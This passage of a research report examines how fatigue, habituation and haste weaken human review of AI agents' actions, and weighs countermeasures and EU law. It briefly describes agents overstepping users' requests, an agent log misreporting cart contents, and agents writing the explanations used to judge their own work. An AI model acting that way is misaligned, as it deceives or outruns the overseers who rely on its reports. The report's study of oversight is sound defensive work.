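| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

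A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a sign that, as users gain experience, they switch from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

People who approve each action can refuse individual requests, so they rarely need to interrupt. We should therefore expect some increase in interruptions when they stop approving each action, and that increase does not show that they catch as many mistakes as before. Only 32% of interruptions were to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much.

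Anthropic's further explanations are that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with settings that make them approve each action. Users who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also probably more enthusiastic about the agent than those who give up after 20, and may have been readier to let it work alone from the beginning.

Some of the increase in reliance may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had merely become careless, their results should not have improved so much. However, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded, so the improvement is less certain than if people had checked the results.

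### Fatigue, habit, trust or haste

A user might approve almost all of an agent's requests because she is tired, because she has stopped noticing them, because the agent has been reliable enough for her to trust it, or because she wants to finish sooner. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Users miss more harmful requests after long hours or lost sleep, and fewer after rest |
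| Habituation | Users miss more after many similar requests, even when rested, and notice a request that looks different |
| Justified trust | Users approve more as the agent improves, but still refuse most harmful requests |
| Saving time | Users check less when they are in a hurry or when checking takes long |

Most testers in the dangerous-command test approved a request they should have refused, which suggests that justified trust is not the full explanation. Habituation fits better. Hyrax also reports that people reject 39% of the agent's plans, whereas users who were simply too tired or too trusting to say no would probably accept most of them. Plans are less frequent than command requests, and people may find them more worth reading. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is only indirect evidence that they check plans more carefully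 for danger.

Saving time may often be a sensible reason not to read every request. At ten seconds each, 1,000 requests take nearly three hours to read. A user whose agent works on a disposable copy of her files could reasonably decide not to read them, but the same decision would be complacent if the agent had access to a company's customer records.

Habituation could also explain why hospital staff ignore software while programmers obey it. Both habitually click whatever lets them get on with their work, which means overriding an alert for a doctor and approving a request for a programmer. The same loss of attention therefore produces under-reliance in hospitals and over-reliance in programming. This fits the theory that people under strain fall back on whatever they usually do.

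### Tired from supervising AI

Supervising an agent may also cause fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue caused by using or supervising AI too much.

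Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. Workers who used several AI tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. Those with brain fry were more likely to make errors and to want to leave their jobs.

The survey question was whether people had ever felt this way, so the 14% includes those who had felt it only once. The survey also does not establish that supervising agents caused the fatigue. According to one of the researchers, several of the people affected were known as high performers, and they may have had more work in general. Search Engine Journal reports that Bedard called the findings an early warning.

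More errors do not necessarily mean more over-reliance, because some of them may occur in tasks that involve no AI.

### Real stakes without random assignment

The sources from workplaces and roads rarely combine a measure of fatigue with a measure of reliance.

| Evidence | Measure of fatigue | Measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo field trials | None | Hands off the wheel, other activities |
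| AAA Foundation | Fatigue and fidgeting | Use of automation, side tasks |
| NTSB investigations | Indirect evidence after the crash | Gaze, braking and steering |
| Hospital alert records | None | Alerts overridden |
| Nurses in the study by Slight and colleagues | Reported loss of vigilance | Alerts overridden |
| Breast screening with AI | None | Reading time, which is ambiguous |
| Survey of radiologists | Burnout | Amount of AI use only |
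| Claude Code usage and testers | None | Approvals; interruptions; response to a dangerous command |
| BCG survey | Workers' own reports | None |

These sources cover conditions that experiments cannot easily reproduce. The drivers in the NTSB cases were risking their lives, and the San Antonio driver had driven his car thousands of miles. The doctors in the alert studies had received the same warnings for months or years.

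But nobody assigned these people at random to be tired or rested. Anthropic could compare approvals at 3 a.m. with approvals at 10 a.m., but a programmer who works at 3 a.m. may have an urgent deadline or prefer working at night. In hospitals, night staff see different patients and have fewer colleagues to consult.

In most of the records, the right decision is also unknown. A hospital with rotating shifts could reduce both problems by comparing the same doctors by day and by night, recording how long they had slept, and having pharmacists who did not know the time of each alert judge which of the overridden alerts had been correct.

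## What oversight design can do about tired or stressed operators

A measure that counters one cause of poor checking may do nothing about another. A break helps a reviewer whose attention has faded after two hours of work, but not one who slept only three hours. A break or more sleep may not help a user who has learned that the agent's requests are nearly always harmless. Few experiments have tested countermeasures on people who were tired or stressed, so most of the evidence comes from rested volunteers or computer simulations.

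### Limits on hours and rotation

Limits on working hours reduce sleep loss. Rotating reviewers between tasks shortens the time each spends on the same dull task, so it should help with passive fatigue, but a reviewer who has been awake for 20 hours will be sleepy whichever task she moves to.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale of radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls (decisions to call a patient back for more tests) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If the fall was steady, the rate averaged 75% for the first 50 readings and 69% for the rest. Giving the second half to a fresh colleague would raise the overall average from 72% to 75%, or three more correct recalls for every 100 patients who needed one. This is only a calculation,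 and Cowley and Gale were studying the effects of time of day, which may explain part of the fall.

Hours are worth limiting mainly because tired people may overlook problems that trigger no alarm and may struggle when they have to work without the aid. Tired students in the life-support experiment did not accept more wrong advice, so the case for limits does not depend on that risk. None of the experiments on sleep loss or monotony compared shift lengths or rotation schedules, so they don't establish how many hours are too many.

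Both measures need more staff. They also create more handovers, and a reviewer who has just arrived does not know what the agent has been doing.

### Fewer requests for approval

An organisation can also give each reviewer fewer decisions to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a filter that lets an AI agent carry out actions that look safe and sends the rest to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. Each request after that lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th.

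| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, reviewing every action is less safe than reviewing about two thirds of them. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption about how reviewers tire, and no people took part. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, and Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, so the high percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

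An invented example with more typical numbers shows when a filter helps. An agent makes 200 requests, of which 4 are harmful. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests, and a tired reviewer catches 60%. A filter could cut the list to 40 requests that include, on average, 3.6 of the 4 harmful ones.

| Invented example | Missed by the filter | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed, of 4 |
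|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer, all 200 requests | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tired reviewer, all 200 requests | – | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Filter, then a reviewer who catches 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Filter, then a reviewer who catches 60% | 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.84 |

The filter more than halves the number of misses if the shorter list keeps the reviewer fresh. If she is tired from lack of sleep, she may still catch only 60%, and the filter then slightly increases the number of misses. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the requests themselves tire her.

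Even if the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests she sees, the filter has to pass on at least two thirds of them for the two together to do better than a tired reviewer alone. The example also assumes that harmful requests are as easy to spot among the 40 as among the 200. They could be easier to spot, because 9% of the requests are now harmful instead of 2%, or harder, because the filter has removed the plainly safe requests and left the doubtful ones.

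Finally, the example assumes that everyone agrees on which four requests are harmful. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe.

One experiment casts doubt on the idea that people make better decisions when they get fewer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

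The standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also did not reliably save time when Yan counted the time they spent setting the rules.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under this system, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Because Yan compared three complete designs, the experiment does not show why people with fewer requests approved more of the bad ones. Participants received at most 18 requests and had little time to tire, so the experiment also does not test whether a filter helps in a long session.

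### More informative requests

The content of an approval request may matter as much as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went ahead without individual approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

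*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide whether to approve an agent's actions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Actions that are hard to reverse could carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing the agent's plan before it starts. No trial has shown that these proposals reduce errors among tired users.

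Asking operators for fewer approvals also does not remove the work of checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that somebody must decide in advance what the agent may do, keep enough records to notice when it goes wrong, and repair any damage. A programmer who approves fewer requests at night may have more to review in the morning, although she may be more alert by then.

### Making people look at evidence first

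Designers can require operators to think before they accept an agent's answer, for example by asking them for their own judgment first. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. They are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting answers, which is useful if tired or hurried operators tend to rely on it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed results. In single-decision tasks, forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. The forcing functions worked especially badly for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If fatigue makes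 operators similarly unwilling to make an effort, forcing functions may fail with those who most need them.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load, while combining the two kinds may not have helped and may even have been harmful. But participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, so designers cannot choose between such measures by asking users which they prefer.

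Better displays can also raise confidence without reducing mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people looked for errors in a web-browsing agent's work. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (an effect of 0.65 on a scale like Cohen's d), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, the effect on accuracy could be larger or smaller than it appears.

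The evidence also has to be independent of the agent. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

Requiring operators to run a check is not enough if they can choose the wrong one. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an AI agent's output but did not obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they did obtain. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although they found far more of the defects in some than in others.

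This resembles the early-morning life-support experiment, in which extra checking did not improve repairs. A useful requirement would therefore direct operators to evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong. For example, a hospital could ask a pharmacist to enter a patient's weight from the chart before she approves a dose that depends on it, rather than asking her to tick a box marked "checked".

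At 20 seconds each, such checks would add 67 minutes to a list of 200 requests but only 13 minutes to a list of 40. If operators then feel hurried, the requirement could bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Ghosh and colleagues note that people have tended to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating.

### Alarms that are hard to miss

An alarm signals when the operator should look, so she does not have to stay vigilant for hours. This could help tired operators notice problems they might otherwise miss.

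Alarms do not guarantee a response. The driver in the San Antonio crash received two warnings to look at the road and still did not brake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures could prompt people to look more closely, but the effect did not always last.

The main drawback is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of harmful requests and 5% of safe ones. Among 200 requests, 4 of them harmful, it would on average go off for 3.6 harmful requests and 9.8 safe ones, so 73% of the alarms would be false. An operator could learn to dismiss these alarms, as hospital staff dismiss useless alerts.

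Stress can narrow attention, so designers also need to consider where the evidence appears. Putting the most relevant reading beside the agent's recommendation should make checking easier, though none of the stress experiments tested this.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting requests it knows are harmful and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic did this once with its paid testers, using a dangerous command. A hospital or software company could do it regularly and compare the results by time of day and point in the shift.

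One reviewer would need to take many tests before her score was precise enough to be useful. If she catches 12 of 20 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. At one test a shift, 100 tests would take her several months, so it makes more sense to combine results across a team.

Planted cases might also improve vigilance. A reviewer who learns that she missed one may try harder, and she rarely gets such feedback from real cases when the agent makes few errors. Parasuraman's team also found that people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But Anthropic used its test only to measure oversight, and did not show that testing people makes them catch more real errors.

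If an organisation tests reviewers by planting harmful commands, software has to stop each command before it can do any harm. The tests also add to reviewers' workload, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. If managers punish low scores, reviewers can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. The organisation should therefore also count the safe requests that reviewers refuse, or it may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

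### Secondary tasks against monotony

A second task could keep a bored operator engaged or distract her at the wrong moment. Matthews reports two driving simulator experiments with mixed results. In one, drivers answered text messages by typing or speaking. Both kinds of reply slowed their response to an emergency after normal driving but sped it up after a period of automated driving.

This pattern fits the disengagement account of passive fatigue, in which people with too little to do benefit from some activity. However, typing also increased participants' self-reported distress and reduced their self-reported engagement. Speaking had the same effects, but they were smaller.

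In the other experiment, drivers held a telephone conversation or played a trivia game. Both activities kept them more engaged, but neither changed how quickly they responded to the emergency, with or without automation. A designer who judged a secondary task by how engaged people felt would have picked the wrong one, because drivers in the first experiment reacted faster even though they felt worse.

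Matthews is unsure whether spoken replies to texts are a practical countermeasure. The San Antonio crash shows the danger of drawing a driver's eyes away from the road. For someone supervising an AI agent, a safer extra task might be part of the supervision itself, such as predicting what the agent will do next. That idea has not yet been tested on tired people.

### Monitoring the operator's state

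People cannot always tell how impaired they are, as the 2023 driving experiment suggested. Sensors could detect a decline that the operator has not noticed.

The US Army wants to use wearable sensors in helicopters to record signals such as pilots' heart activity and pupil size, according to *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026). Software would use these signals to predict when a pilot's flying was about to get worse, so that the aircraft could automate more of the work. In the paper's experiment, several signals responded to fatigue during laboratory tasks and simulated flight, and pupil diameter responded especially clearly.

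Interpreting the signals is harder. In earlier research, pupils shrank with fatigue and widened under a high workload. The two effects could cancel out in a pilot who is both exhausted and overloaded, and her pupils could look normal when she most needs help. Kelley and colleagues write that researchers have yet to define how these signals relate to performance. Their experiment supports using sensors to detect fatigue but did not test whether a monitoring system prevents errors.

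Such a system can also miss operators who are awake but not checking. Even a perfect drowsiness detector might not have flagged the San Antonio driver, though eye tracking could have caught his glances at the screen. Monitoring also requires staff to let their employer collect intimate data about their bodies, and a system that often misjudges them will add more false alarms.

### Automation that takes over when the operator is impaired

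A system that detects that an operator is tired could give her less to do. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with software called FALCON, which decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image, based partly on how many images the expert has already seen.

On one set of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different divisions of the work, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best of four methods that treat the expert as equally reliable all day. On three other sets, it led by between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. When every method was trained for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with experts who stayed sharp and 5.0 points with experts who tired quickly.

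The experts in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON using the fall in accuracy from the 1997 mammogram data, and it again did best. They have not tried it with working radiologists. They also assume that the images the AI handles do not tire the expert at all, which would not be true of someone who has to watch the AI at work.

Sorting images is also a favourable case because the expert never has to take over an image halfway through, whereas a driver or plant operator may have to take over suddenly. In the life-support experiment, the more automated aid helped sleepy students while it worked but left them slower to identify faults by hand. If a system automates more whenever the operator is impaired and then fails, she has to take over when she is least able to.

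Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that when the aid works, a tired operator mishandles 5% of faults with a simple version and 2% with a highly automated one. When the aid fails, she mishandles 20% of faults if she is used to the simple version and 40% if she is used to the automated one. The automated version then produces fewer errors overall if it fails in less than about 13% of cases. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as one made while the aid is working, the automated version does less harm overall only if it fails in less than about 1.5% of cases.

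Over a longer period, operators may also lose skills they no longer use, a risk that Ibrahim and colleagues raise about people who rely on AI models for tasks they could do themselves. An organisation could reduce both problems by giving operators regular manual practice while they are rested. It could also give the agent less power when the overseer is tired, using software that limits the agent to actions that are easy to undo or holds risky ones until a second person is available. These limits would cause delays, which would be acceptable for most software but not for an aircraft in flight.

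### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

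Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention the overseer's fatigue, stress or working hours. Employment law may limit those hours for other reasons, but a supplier could meet the article's wording on automation bias without considering who will use the system on night shifts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on suppliers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Fatigue is part of that context, since the employer, not the supplier, usually decides how long people work.

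Warning operators that an aid can fail may also be a weak remedy. In the early-morning life-support study, the experimenters gave participants this warning, but most repairs were still wrong when the aid failed.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two tired reviewers each miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of false matches will get past both. Two people on the same night shift who look at the same convincing images will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

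The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have a system that assesses the driver's alertness and warns them if they are drowsy, and another that warns them if they are distracted. The requirements took effect in stages from July 2022. The AI Act's article on oversight contains nothing similar for people who supervise AI.

### Is human review a false assurance?

Some critics argue that a human reviewer makes an organisation feel safe without making it much safer. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that users of AI agents have to pursue their own goals while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing side effects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe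 an "illusion of accountability" when the agent's record of its steps does not help people find its errors.

Relying on reviewers can do harm beyond the errors they miss, because a company that trusts them may give an agent access it would otherwise withhold, and may blame them when something goes wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes another weakness, in which the system that took an action also writes the explanation and validation that people use to judge it. A reviewer who reads only those is relying on the agent's own account of its work.

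Most of Claude Code's paid testers approved a dangerous command, which strongly supports the critics of human review. Defenders can reply that the same experiment shows how to measure the problem. An organisation has to test its reviewers to know how many dangerous commands they catch, and if they catch few, it can stop depending on them for that job.

They can also point out that the alternative is imperfect. Yan's figures imply that people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while the AI reviewer blocked about 54%. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer either on its own.

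Using both a human reviewer and software might work better. If the person misses 40% of unwanted actions, the software misses 46%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 18% of unwanted actions get past both (0.40 × 0.46). If the software misses everything the person misses, 40% still get through, the same as with the person alone. A reviewer who knows that software has already screened an action may also check it less carefully and miss more. An organisation can measure how much a second check adds by planting harmful requests and recording which ones get past the person, the software, or both.
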